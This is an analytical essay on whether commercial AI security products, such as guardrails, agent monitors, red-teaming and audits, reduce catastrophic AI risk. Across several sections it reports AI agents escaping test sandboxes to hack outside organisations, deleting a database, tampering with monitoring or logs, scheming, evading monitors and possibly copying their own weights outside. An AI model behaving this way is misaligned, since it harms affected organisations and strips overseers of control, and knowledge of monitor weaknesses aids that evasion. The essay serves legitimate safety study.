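# Can commercial AI security products reduce catastrophic AI risk?

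## What AI security products are, and which risks they are asked to reduce

AI security products are products and services sold to make AI systems safer to use, or to defend people and organisations against AI systems. They include software that filters what users type into a chatbot, software that monitors AI systems as they run, paid attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, tools that search for flaws in ordinary code, and audits and insurance policies. Most customers are other companies. Some founders and investors hope the same products will also make an AI catastrophe less likely. It is also possible that the industry profits from fear of catastrophe but prevents only ordinary losses. To judge which is right, one has to know what the products do, who buys them, and where in an AI system they operate.

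### The main kinds of product

Most AI applications run on a model, a large program that has learned from text and other data. A few companies, usually called AI labs, build the most capable models, and many others rent them. A guardrail is a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI system or dangerous output from it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one to companies that build applications on rented models, and it operates between the user and the model. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the customer sets how strictly to filter categories such as hate, violence and "prompt attack" (text meant to make a model ignore its instructions), and can add its own banned topics and words. The suggested uses are modest, such as stopping a bank's chatbot from giving illegal investment advice, removing personal details from call-centre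 summaries, and blocking the names of competitors.

An AI agent takes many actions by itself, using software tools, to complete a task. An agent monitor records those actions and raises an alert or stops them. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor for companies whose programmers use coding agents. It intervenes after the agent has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. Fixed rules settle about 55% of actions immediately. A cheap language model reviews the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger, more expensive model, which scores each one for severity from 1 to 10. The customer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Most of the harms on Apollo's list are familiar corporate security problems, such as leaked data, deleted code and broken servers, but the list also includes agents that switch off logs or tamper with the monitoring itself.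 Corporate security departments are the natural buyers. SoftBank's security chief, quoted in Fortune (2026), valued a similar product from Zenity because it lets SoftBank "confidently deploy AI agents across the enterprise".

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and evaluation is the broader work of measuring what a system can do. The buyers are AI labs and sometimes governments. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government among those that have used the company's work or collaborated with it. Irregular runs simulations in which a new model either tries to hack or is attacked. Most of this testing happens before release, and in some tests the lab turns off the model's safeguards to see its full ability.

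Interpretability tools try to show which internal patterns drive a model's behaviour, something even its developers understand poorly. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico, the company's platform for teams that train or adapt models. Teams can use it to find out, for instance, whether a prediction rests on real biology or on a quirk of the data. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, enterprise customers pay $1,000 per user per month, and Goodfire's custom research projects can cost seven figures.

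AI-assisted cyber defence uses AI to protect ordinary software. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced a service that scans the code of the lab's business customers for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an intruder could exploit, and proposes repairs, ideally before an attacker finds the flaws.

Audits and insurance operate outside the AI system. The industry term for testing and certifying a system so that others can rely on it is assurance. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents and wants its customers to trust them, bought insurance for the agents after they passed a certification called AIUC-1. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the testing involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. How far customers should trust the certificate is debatable because, as Zeltser points out, one company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs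 the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders answer that lax testing would cost them money, since they would bear losses on the agents they had certified.

### Near-term harm, serious risk, and who gets the protection

AI risks differ in scale and source. Near-term harm is damage already occurring at ordinary scale, such as data leaks, fraud and faulty actions by agents. A serious risk, or catastrophic risk, is a risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or comparable harm to society. Harm at either scale can come from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, or from loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by acting against the wishes of those who run it.

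Misuse ranges from everyday harms, such as a fraudster writing scam messages with a chatbot, to catastrophic ones, such as someone getting a model's help with a biological weapon. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned survey of research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Loss of control can likewise be minor, as when an agent briefly escapes its user's control and deletes the wrong database. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for the much graver case of a system outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the abilities for that.

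More serious incidents have since occurred at the lower end of the scale. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations. Irregular had left the connection open by mistake, and in one scenario it had given the models a fictional target whose name matched a real website. This was loss of control in the wide sense, because nobody running the tests wanted it, but it fell well short of the grave sense, because Irregular was still able to cut the connection and did so.

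Apollo's monitor scores an agent's actions on a scale that ends at 10, which stands for "catastrophic for the organisation". It is sensible for a company to want protection from such actions, but a catastrophe for an organisation is different from a catastrophe for society. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the firm whose decision caused it an externality. If every bank in the world fitted a perfect guardrail to its chatbot, the banks would be safe but the public would be no safer, because someone who wants help with a pathogen would not use a bank's chatbot. That person could use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers cannot recall such models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where nobody is watching.

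Some products do protect people other than the customer. Fixing widely used free software protects everyone who runs it, and a lab that delays a model after a bad test result protects people outside the lab. But customers have no particular reason to prefer products that protect others. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and encourages them to found companies, concedes that "markets are terrible at pricing safety."

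### How large the market is, and what the forecasts count

The market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August 2026 that spending on what it calls "securing AI" would be $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. For 2026 it names four segments: application security ($508 million), control over how staff use AI ($433 million), governance platforms ($275 million) and gateways that route a company's traffic to models ($251 million). The remaining $1,368 million, or 48% of the total, is listed as "other" and has no description beyond the general one for the whole market, which is software and platforms that help organisations use AI safely, responsibly and within the rules.

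Gartner's definition of the "securing AI" market excludes security products that merely use AI to detect or respond to threats (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*). Anthropic's code scanner therefore probably does not count, and insurance should not either, because it is neither software nor a platform.

Dell'Oro Group's *AI Systems Security Market to Rise from Zero to Nearly $8 B* (2026), published in May, forecasts a slower rise, from "essentially zero" to nearly $8 billion by 2030, with about 60 vendors competing. The category is new, and analysts are still deciding what belongs in it. Dell'Oro counts the protection of models, applications and agents, including red-teaming, guardrails and agent security, and treats governance as part of a broader market. This choice of scope explains some of the disagreement with Gartner, but hardly all of it. Gartner's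 growth rate of 83% for 2026 implies that buyers had already spent about $1.5 billion in 2025, when Dell'Oro presumably puts spending close to zero.

Spending on AI security is small by either estimate. A September forecast from Gartner, analysed by Software Strategies Blog, put all information security spending in 2026 at $247.5 billion, and spending on securing AI equals little more than 1% of that. Dell'Oro expects businesses to spend nearly $400 billion on AI systems in 2030, of which $8 billion would be 2%. By comparison, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, estimates in *The case for AGI safety products* that conventional IT security is worth 5–10% of the IT market, and he uses that ratio to argue that AI safety could become a huge business. Neither forecast breaks spending down by the size of the danger it addresses, so a filter for personal data adds to the total in the same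 way as a test for help with bioweapons.

### Three claims about fear

People who say that fear of AI creates a market opportunity may mean that frightened buyers spend more, that the spending makes the world safer, or that sellers have a reason to spread fear. People often make these claims together and treat evidence for one as evidence for another, even though any one of them can be true when the others are false.

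Fear of catastrophic AI risk can raise security spending without reducing that risk. For example, a company's directors might read about engineered pathogens and respond by buying a filter that removes phone numbers from chatbot transcripts. The filter may be worth its price, but it doesn't reduce the risk from pathogens. Vendors don't necessarily gain by frightening buyers, either. If the news has already alarmed every buyer, a vendor adds little by repeating it, and if the directors are frightened enough to cancel their AI agents, the firm that monitors those agents loses a customer. A lab that sells both models and security has even more to lose.

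Spending can also make the world safer when the buyer isn't motivated by fear. SoftBank's security chief talked about control and growth, and other companies buy because a regulation or contract requires it. If such a purchase leads someone to repair a flaw in software that hospitals and power stations also run, the public benefits regardless of the buyer's motives or the seller's claims.

Sellers can also have a reason to spread fear even when frightened customers don't spend more. BlueDot Impact notes that governments can mandate safety once companies can buy it, so alarmed legislators can require companies to buy a product. Fear may also help sellers raise money from investors. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston, who founded a venture fund for such companies, calls the danger "a massive opportunity" for the right founders. In September 2026, weeks after the news of the escapes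 from its tests, Irregular was in talks to raise more than $100 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Calcalist's *Irregular* coverage, though the talks don't show that its tests had become safer.

A warning can be true even when the company giving it has a motive to exaggerate. Apollo opens its sales case with agents that broke out of test environments and hacked real organisations. Citing these incidents serves Apollo's interests, but they did happen. The motive to exaggerate does justify demanding data that outsiders can check. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software had reported a great many dangerous flaws but withheld the details, in effect asking for trust.

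### Four questions to ask of any product

One question is whether the product works against the dangerous system or person. Apollo reports that, in a test of 1,965 actions, its monitor caught 92.9% of high-severity failures and blocked no harmless actions. Apollo made the test set by planting failures in recordings of real sessions. The result is decent evidence about the mistakes of current agents, but weaker evidence about a more capable agent that knows about the monitor and tries to evade it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Transfer is the degree to which a tool built for today's customers also works against more dangerous future systems, and much of the case for these products depends on it.

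Even an effective product can reduce a risk only if it is deployed where that risk arises. BlueDot Impact argues for safety checks at every layer of AI, as in card payments, where the shop's processor, the card network and the bank can each check for fraud. This argument is reasonable for scams and leaks, but some of the worst behaviour appears before any customer is involved. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) drew that lesson from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models carried out the breach by themselves during safety testing, so a monitor on a customer's laptops would have made no difference.

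For the product to reduce risk, somebody also has to pay for it and act on its warnings. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update said that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The true share may be higher because maintainers do not always report fixes.

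Finally, AI security products may lead people to take more risks, offsetting some or all of the safety gained. Economists call this risk compensation. Protection makes each risk seem smaller, so people take more of them. Sellers of AI security come close to advertising this effect. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) presented monitoring as a way to end the trade-off between productivity and safety, Goodfire says that the internals that make a model interpretable also make it more capable, and Ralston argues that the acceleration everyone wants will stall unless someone reduces the risks. Faster adoption may well be worth having, but any estimate of these products' net effect on risk has to include it.

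A hypothetical example shows how the four answers combine. Suppose a monitor recognises 90% of the dangerous actions it sees and covers half the places where such actions occur, and its owners act on half its alarms in time. It then prevents 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%, of the harm, leaving 77.5%. If the reassured owners then give their agents 30% more dangerous work, and harm grows in proportion, the total harm is 0.775 × 1.3, or about 1.01 times what it would have been with the old workload and no monitor.

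## The argument that profitable products can reduce the largest risks

Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn has made the most detailed case that the same products can earn money and reduce catastrophic risk. He published it in January 2026, alongside the news that Apollo would become a company. He calls them "AGI safety products". By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less sure that his arguments hold for superintelligence. The fields he considers promising include evaluation, agent monitoring, interpretability and red-teaming, so many AI security products now on sale may qualify as AGI safety products.

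His argument depends on four claims: that safety tools built for today's AI will keep working on more capable systems; that the faults customers pay to fix resemble those that could lead to catastrophe; that safety research needs more money than donors can quickly provide; and that companies that care only about profit are likely to build the products too late or badly.

Hobbhahn says that nearly everything depends on transfer, meaning how much product work also helps reduce catastrophic risk. When transfer is too low, he says, turning research into a product distracts from safety more than it helps. The transfer required depends on how much revenue lets the organisation grow. Suppose a research group of 20 people moves 10 of them to a product, and sales pay for 20 more product staff. If an hour of product work is a fraction *t* as effective against catastrophic risk as an hour of research,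 the group's output goes from the equivalent of 20 researchers to 10 + 30*t*, which is higher only if *t* is above one third. If the other 10 researchers later move to the product too, output becomes 40*t* and the threshold rises to one half. Hobbhahn gives no figure for *t*. He considers monitoring the best candidate for high transfer, but concedes that nobody has yet verified the idea in practice.

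### Whether today's tools will work on later systems

Hobbhahn expects AGI to come from some version of current methods. These combine the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a great deal of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on longer and longer tasks. He allows for breakthroughs in memory and continual learning but doubts that they would change the basic approach. On that assumption, some tools should last better than others. Software for running evaluations depends little on how a model works inside, and computer security often doesn't depend on it at all. Interpretability methods may carry over only in part. Hobbhahn grants that a model's written reasoning may become unreadable, but he expects the commands it sends to other software to stay in English or code for longer, so monitors could still check those.

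The evidence since January has mostly been discouraging. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, performs better than earlier models and is also better at avoiding monitoring. Hobbhahn now also warns, in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. His fallback, that monitors can still read actions, still holds to some extent. But a deleted log file looks much the same whether the agent was careless or hiding something, and the agent's reasoning was often the best way to tell which.

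A testing tool can also work on new models even when its earlier results don't apply to them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) moved evaluations to second place in the group's research on scheming, in which models knowingly deceive people to pursue their own goals, on the grounds that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The testing software may run on the next model, but someone has to run it again because a clean result for the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

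An older essay in favour of safety companies, *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, addresses the worry that customers will reward ideas that work only on current technology. It argues that people can probably detect when such an idea stops working and use the failure as evidence. This is plausible for a filter that starts letting through obvious abuse, but less plausible for a monitor that a model has learned to evade, because the monitor would raise no alarms, just as if the model were behaving well.

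Some researchers believe that making AI safe first requires theoretical progress, for instance in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what a goal-directed agent is. Hobbhahn says his argument should not convince them. Nobody buys theory, and he thinks market pressure harms it, because an organisation without a business case has to switch to work that has one. He would leave theory, and most work on AI governance, to non-profits. That division of labour is reasonable as long as donors keep funding the theory and companies don't hire away the theorists.

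### Whether customers' faults resemble catastrophic ones

Hobbhahn admits that in many ways the two sets of problems don't overlap. Customers want models that keep secrets and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. An AI lab worried about catastrophe wants to be sure that the models it uses internally are not scheming. He sees overlap in two situations. Sometimes both problems require the same missing method, such as a reliable way of reading a model's internals. Sometimes the everyday fix is also part of the larger one, as when access controls that stop a dishonest employee also restrict a misaligned model.

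He also thinks the overlap has grown. Since late 2024, researchers have observed what he calls "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted. Ordinary users now encounter some of them too. For example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a database. Common failures give developers many examples to learn from.

BlueDot Impact's essay in favour of safety start-ups goes further and treats revenue as a check on whether the work matters. It argues that a grant-funded project can continue for years by persuading grantmakers, whereas a company finds out from its sales whether anyone wants its product. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* repeats the argument and adds a comment by Dave Orr that non-profit funding cycles are annual and feedback is rare.

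Customer feedback can show whether a product is useful to the buyer, but buyers can only give feedback on what they notice. A bank's programmers will notice within a morning if a monitor is slow or keeps blocking harmless commands. If they never encounter a scheming model, though, they can't tell whether the monitor would have caught one. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, which recommends customers as a source of feedback, concedes in a footnote that a company relying on them is grounded in society's perception of reality and only indirectly in reality itself.

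Apollo Research's product range suggests what customers reward. The standard version of its monitor, Watcher, adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent, while a Lite version adds only 1–3%. In the company's test, the standard version caught 92.9% of high-severity failures and Lite caught 88.4%. Choosing Lite thus saves a few per cent of the agent's cost but raises the share of these failures missed by nearly two thirds, from 7.1% to 11.6%. That may be a sensible trade for a firm whose agents make recoverable mistakes, but it would be a strange one for a lab worried about losing control of a model.

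### The same monitor in a bank and in an AI lab

Suppose a bank's programmers use coding agents and its security team installs a monitor like Watcher. The team lists which code is public and which systems are live, bans unapproved software packages, and sets stricter rules for the staff who run the infrastructure. Later, an AI lab installs the same product to supervise the agents that do its research.

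Much of what a commercial security product does also applies to catastrophic risk. The same machinery checks and blocks actions in both cases. More importantly, Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals, not as financial loss. It divides this into damage to systems, such as leaked data, and signs that the user's intentions no longer steer the agent. Most failures today involve damage, but Apollo expects signs of lost steering to dominate as agents run for longer. An agent that gives itself new privileges, or starts other agents outside the monitor's view, is a nuisance to a bank, but it is also doing roughly what a lab would fear from a model trying to escape control.

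The monitor is not as strong relative to the agent inside a lab as it is at the bank. The bank's agent and its judge are both models that anyone can rent; by default, Watcher's final judge is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The lab's agent may be a new model that is more capable than any judge an outside vendor can offer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that labs often respond by building monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside the labs. It calls on labs to substantiate several claims about them, including that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a model running itself without permission, and that they deserve trust. The last claim is hard to substantiate because a monitor built from the same family of models as the agent may share its faults.

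Full coverage is also easier for the bank than for a lab, because the bank can send all its agents' traffic through one gateway. Apollo Research launched Watcher in February 2026 with Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway collects agent logs from across an organisation. A lab's models also act during training and testing, and its staff may use a model internally long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use, when a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, which a monitoring product doesn't supply, as on the model.

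Even the same detection rate has different consequences at the bank and in the lab. If agents at the bank make ten serious mistakes, a monitor that catches 92.9% will stop about nine, and the bank is much better off. If a model in the lab deliberately makes ten attempts, and the monitor has the same independent chance of catching each, the chance of stopping all ten is only 48%. The lab might do better than the bank, because it can shut the model down at the first alarm and investigate, so a persistent model would probably not get ten attempts. But if one success is enough, for example in copying the model's own parameters to an outside server, the monitor would still miss about one first attempt in fourteen. In Apollo's test, the monitor flagged every failure rated 9 or 10, but those failures were planted, whereas a scheming model would choose when to act.

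So far the labs seem to have wanted Apollo's expertise more than its product. During 2026 Apollo attacked two monitoring systems that labs had built for their own coding agents, Anthropic's "auto mode" and OpenAI's "Codex auto-review", and it is working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it found in Codex auto-review. Knowledge seems to be moving between Apollo's work with labs and its commercial work, but the direction is unclear. Hobbhahn's argument requires that what Apollo learns from customers such as banks helps the labs. Apollo says, however, that Watcher's default settings come from its research on the most advanced models. If knowledge mostly flows from the labs to the banks, the banks get a good product and the labs gain little from the sales, except perhaps through the money.

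### Money for research, and the investors who provide it

The money matters to Hobbhahn because he expects safety research to become largely automated. He imagines systems that design and improve evaluations, attacks and monitors with little human help, and that produce better results with more computing power. He guessed that an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing for this in 2026 or 2027. *From Research to Product* says that Apollo Research would like to learn how to turn a sum in the same range into extremely good monitors.

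Philanthropy from a few donors has paid for most of this field so far. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* cites the FTX Future Fund, which gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Donors can also be slow. Luthien, a small non-profit that builds safety tools, said it was converting to a company partly because grant cycles move more slowly than the market it hopes to influence. It had also joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit organisations.

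Some investors now specialise in safety. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund (SAIF) has invested in Lucid Computing, which can prove where an AI computation took place; Chimera, which defends small businesses from cyberattacks; and the AI Underwriting Company. Juniper Ventures invests only in AI assurance. DNV, which has long set standards in safety-critical industries, has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. SAIF and Juniper are both among Apollo's investors.

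Investors of this kind partly address the worry about profit, because founders pay attention to what their investors care about. But the known sums are modest. DNV's commitment is a twentieth of the $50 million that the AI testing company Patronus AI raised in a single round in June 2026, from a group that included general technology investors and Samsung. Specialist investors may well decide which safety companies get started, but if a company needs the amounts Hobbhahn has in mind, investors with no particular interest in preventing catastrophe will probably decide whether it grows.

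### Why not leave it to the market?

Hobbhahn thinks that if these products are profitable, ordinary entrepreneurs would build them without help from people worried about catastrophe, but it would take years longer. At present, he says, somebody has to create the market. The people who understand the largest risks mostly work at AI labs and non-profits, and a purely commercial firm would struggle to replace their experience. Most importantly, such a firm responds to failures that have already happened, but catastrophes have to be prevented before the first one.

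The cases in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* support him, although the essay uses them to argue that the profit motive works. In one, Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its image generator after users made sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. The company acted because its victims could complain and a prosecutor could pursue it, and nobody could rely on the same sequence after a catastrophe.

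Ralston is less concerned about motives. He says investors in safety start-ups are seeking returns, and he calls the danger of AI an opportunity because founders can make a great deal of money by protecting people from it. His models are aviation, where decades of safety work made passengers willing to fly, and cybersecurity, which he values at $300 billion. Aviation is a favorable comparison for his argument because crashes are widely known, they kill the airline's own customers, and other customers can switch airlines. A misaligned model may harm people who have never bought anything from the company that built it.

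Ralston also concedes that some of the gravest dangers are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions, such as existential threats from misaligned systems, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and a society that can no longer agree on what is real. For these he wants public investment, international cooperation and continued research. Hobbhahn hopes to make misaligned systems safer with products, so the two optimists differ on the most important case. The gap is narrower than it first appears, because Ralston's doubt is about purely profit-driven solutions, while Hobbhahn wants companies with a mission and would leave much of the work to non-profits. Still, Ralston's argument does not support the claim that the market will deal with loss of control.

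BlueDot, which supports checks at every layer, also argues that a safety company can gain influence from its position. Its example is Cloudflare, which began by delivering websites faster and became so embedded in the internet that its security decisions now affect billions of people. Hobbhahn also welcomes extra layers, but he still thinks safety work can achieve the most at the labs. A company in Cloudflare's position could stop many scams and some misuse, but not a failure inside a lab.

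### Whether fixing visible faults speeds everything up

A reader of Hobbhahn's essay, who was considering building monitors himself, wondered whether they were really safety products. He thought they might only make AI reliable enough for commercial use, so that people deploy more of it than they would without them. As a test, he suggested imagining an AI company that cares about safety only as far as making money requires, and asking whether the team that makes its models more capable could build the same thing. A critic of BlueDot's essay went further, arguing that AI's tendency to make mistakes slows its development, so removing the mistakes would speed it up.

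Apollo's side replied that good monitors may make consumer applications more capable but are unlikely to advance the most powerful models, which hundreds of lab employees work on full-time. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argues that safety companies add very little to the enormous effort already going into AI capabilities. It cites a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom rejected the view that alignment research should be avoided if it might also advance capabilities. In the exchange about BlueDot's essay, a defender said that labs race for money and national security and would do so with or without better safety research.

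These replies are fairly convincing about frontier research but weaker about adoption, which, as the reader of Hobbhahn's essay pointed out, brings in the revenue that pays for the next model. Supporters of safety products cannot easily claim both that AI needs trust to spread, as Ralston does, and that the products providing this trust have no noticeable effect on how fast it spreads. It would be more consistent to say that the products speed up adoption somewhat, but that better oversight is worth it. That argument again depends on transfer, because a monitor that works only on today's agents would speed up adoption without adding much oversight.

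### What customers do to safety companies

Hobbhahn calls the danger of commercial drift "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety evaluations to labs and find that the labs pay more for capability tests, or for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Or it might find that the labs are too small a market and start selling ordinary businesses products with no clear connection to catastrophic risk.

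Halluminate's revenue suggests that the labs are not short of money. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports its chief executive's claims that four of the five leading American labs with closed models are customers, and that annualised revenue is in the middle eight figures. That would be around $5 million per employee. Selling to other businesses is not a priority. But Halluminate sells training environments for financial work. In August it tested seven leading models on 88 tasks taken from company acquisitions, and the best averaged 51%. The company uses such failures to build environments that train models to do better. Halluminate never set out to be a safety company, so it has not drifted from a safety mission. Its business does indicate that labs will pay to make their models more capable, and that it is a short step from finding a model's weaknesses to training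 them away.

Patronus AI is closer to that step. *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes replicas of websites and company systems where customers can test agents before trusting them with the real systems. Agents also train in these replicas through reinforcement learning, and the headline of the company's announcement (Patronus AI, 2026) describes the product as being for "training and simulation". Revenue grew fifteenfold in a year, and one investor says virtually every frontier lab is now a customer. An agent that has practised a task may well make fewer dangerous mistakes, so the product could improve both safety and capability. It would be hard to tell from the company's revenue which of these the labs were paying for.

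BlueDot says that drifting from a mission can be healthy if the mission was badly conceived. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay pointed out that many successful start-ups change direction at least once, and advised building whatever sells and returning to safety later with more money and a bigger team. That could work, but only if the founders still want to return and their new investors and staff let them.

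Hobbhahn doubts that founders, including himself, can judge this well. He writes that there is an argument for nearly every step away from safety, such as that work on capabilities will enlarge the safety budget, or that building monitors for ordinary faults will teach the company to build better monitors in general. These arguments are dangerous because they are sometimes true. The obvious remedy is to let someone other than the founder judge.

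Apollo has tried to do so. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legally stated public purpose, because it could not meet demand as a non-profit. It reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first seat. A third of the board can object but presumably cannot outvote the rest. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which predates the change, Apollo refuses payment that depends on what it finds and investment from labs that it evaluates. These rules are good, but they do not obviously cover Apollo's newer dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it examines. Watcher runs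 on their models by default, though customers can choose others.

Apollo doesn't seem to have drifted from its mission since then. It still studies scheming, and in October it said it would concentrate on evaluations carried out from inside labs. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its access. A company interested only in selling monitors to banks would be unlikely to assign six people to this work, although the reputation it brings must also help Apollo sell to banks.

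There is less evidence about the other specialists. Goodfire still sells interpretability, though it now advertises more capable models as one of the benefits. Irregular still tests models for labs, and its worst known failure, the open internet connection, was due to carelessness, not a change of mission. Gray Swan works on red-teaming and computer security. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, an online discussion of such companies, one participant listed Goodfire and Gray Swan among the beneficial ones, and another praised Gray Swan's work against jailbreaks. These are opinions about reputation, and nobody in the discussion measured an effect on risk.

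Critics of for-profit safety usually point to much larger companies. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* gives OpenAI as the standard example: a non-profit founded in 2015 that added a for-profit arm in 2019, had dropped "safely" from its stated mission by 2024, and lost about half of its safety researchers that year. Anthropic is more disputed. It began as a safety company and now builds some of the world's most powerful models. The essay defends it for refusing to remove safeguards at the demand of the US Secretary of War, with a $200 million contract at stake, and for first giving its Mythos model to a small group of partners who could find and patch vulnerabilities. A critic in the discussion of start-ups first claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then limited the claim to general-purpose frontier developers. Much of the disagreement is about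 what would have happened without Anthropic, which can't be determined from its conduct. Anthropic also mainly sells models, so its history is better evidence about the temptations of building powerful AI than about those of selling monitors for it.

These cases are too few to establish how often safety companies drift from their missions, and Apollo has been a company for less than a year. Even if three companies had all kept to their missions and were a fair sample, the true drift rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. They are not a fair sample, because people discuss the companies that succeeded or caused a scandal and forget those that closed or quietly changed business. Comparing similar teams that did and did not go commercial would be more informative. Hobbhahn has proposed that funders support a team for six months before it chooses a legal form, then treat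 the money as an investment if it becomes a company or as a donation if it stays a non-profit. This would produce some teams of each kind, although those that found paying customers would have differed from the others before they chose.

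## The argument for engineering and regulating present harms first

Hobbhahn's case depends on whether tools built for today's models will work on later ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rely mainly on defences that work without any understanding of the model. An email scanner, for example, can recognise a link to a fake login page whether a person or an AI wrote the email. They set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's effects to be large, comparing it to the industrial revolution, but to arrive slowly because organisations are slow to change. They also expect most harm to come from the ways people use AI. Slow change would give society time to respond with methods it already has, such as safety engineering, computer security and regulation.

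### Defences downstream of the model

Engineers who certify a self-driving car assess it for use on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on a frontier model itself, such as testing whether it will evade human control or explain how to make bombs. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be downstream, at the places where attackers use a model's output.

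Narayanan and Kapoor's main example in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) is phishing, in which a criminal's message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. The attacker gathers personal details about an employee from social media, asks a model for a persuasive email about an urgent deadline, adds a link to a malicious page, and uses the stolen password to enter the company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the email itself is ordinary and that the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write any emails.

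Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving a model access to the user's personal data and history, even though this could help it judge intentions better. They argue that it would break the basic computer security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and would give thieves a new store of data to steal. They prefer to improve the defences that already work against human criminals: scanners for incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that limit what an intruder can reach, and staff training. For biological weapons, they favour screening attempts to buy the necessary materials.

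If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a very good guardrail can do only so much against misuse, because the text it filters doesn't contain the information needed to recognize misuse. Their argument is more favorable to other AI security products. They think it is much easier to detect misuse afterwards than to prevent it request by request, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account and may also know about an attack that has already happened. This requires a company to host the model and keep records, so it doesn't help with open-weight models that people run themselves. They also want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers can now do, instead of certifying that a model is safe. They say outsiders should lead it because a developer who discovers that its model can automate a whole cyberattack may have no way to fix the problem and would be better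 off not knowing.

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they think models should refuse to produce. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers should choose the right level for each safeguard and that blanket statements favouring one level are unhelpful. A refusal does more harm when more innocent people make the same request. Millions of people want help with emails, but very few need to know how to make a particular virus spread more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning for nude images, where they call blanket refusal a worthwhile trade-off. Their case against safeguards in the model is therefore weakest for rare and extremely dangerous requests, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

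Downstream products also have a commercial advantage, because the buyer gets most of the benefit. A company that buys an email scanner, for example, is protecting itself from theft. The disadvantage is that potential victims pay for protection against a danger somebody else created. Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers have a moral duty to bear some of this cost, but that there is no legal way to make them.

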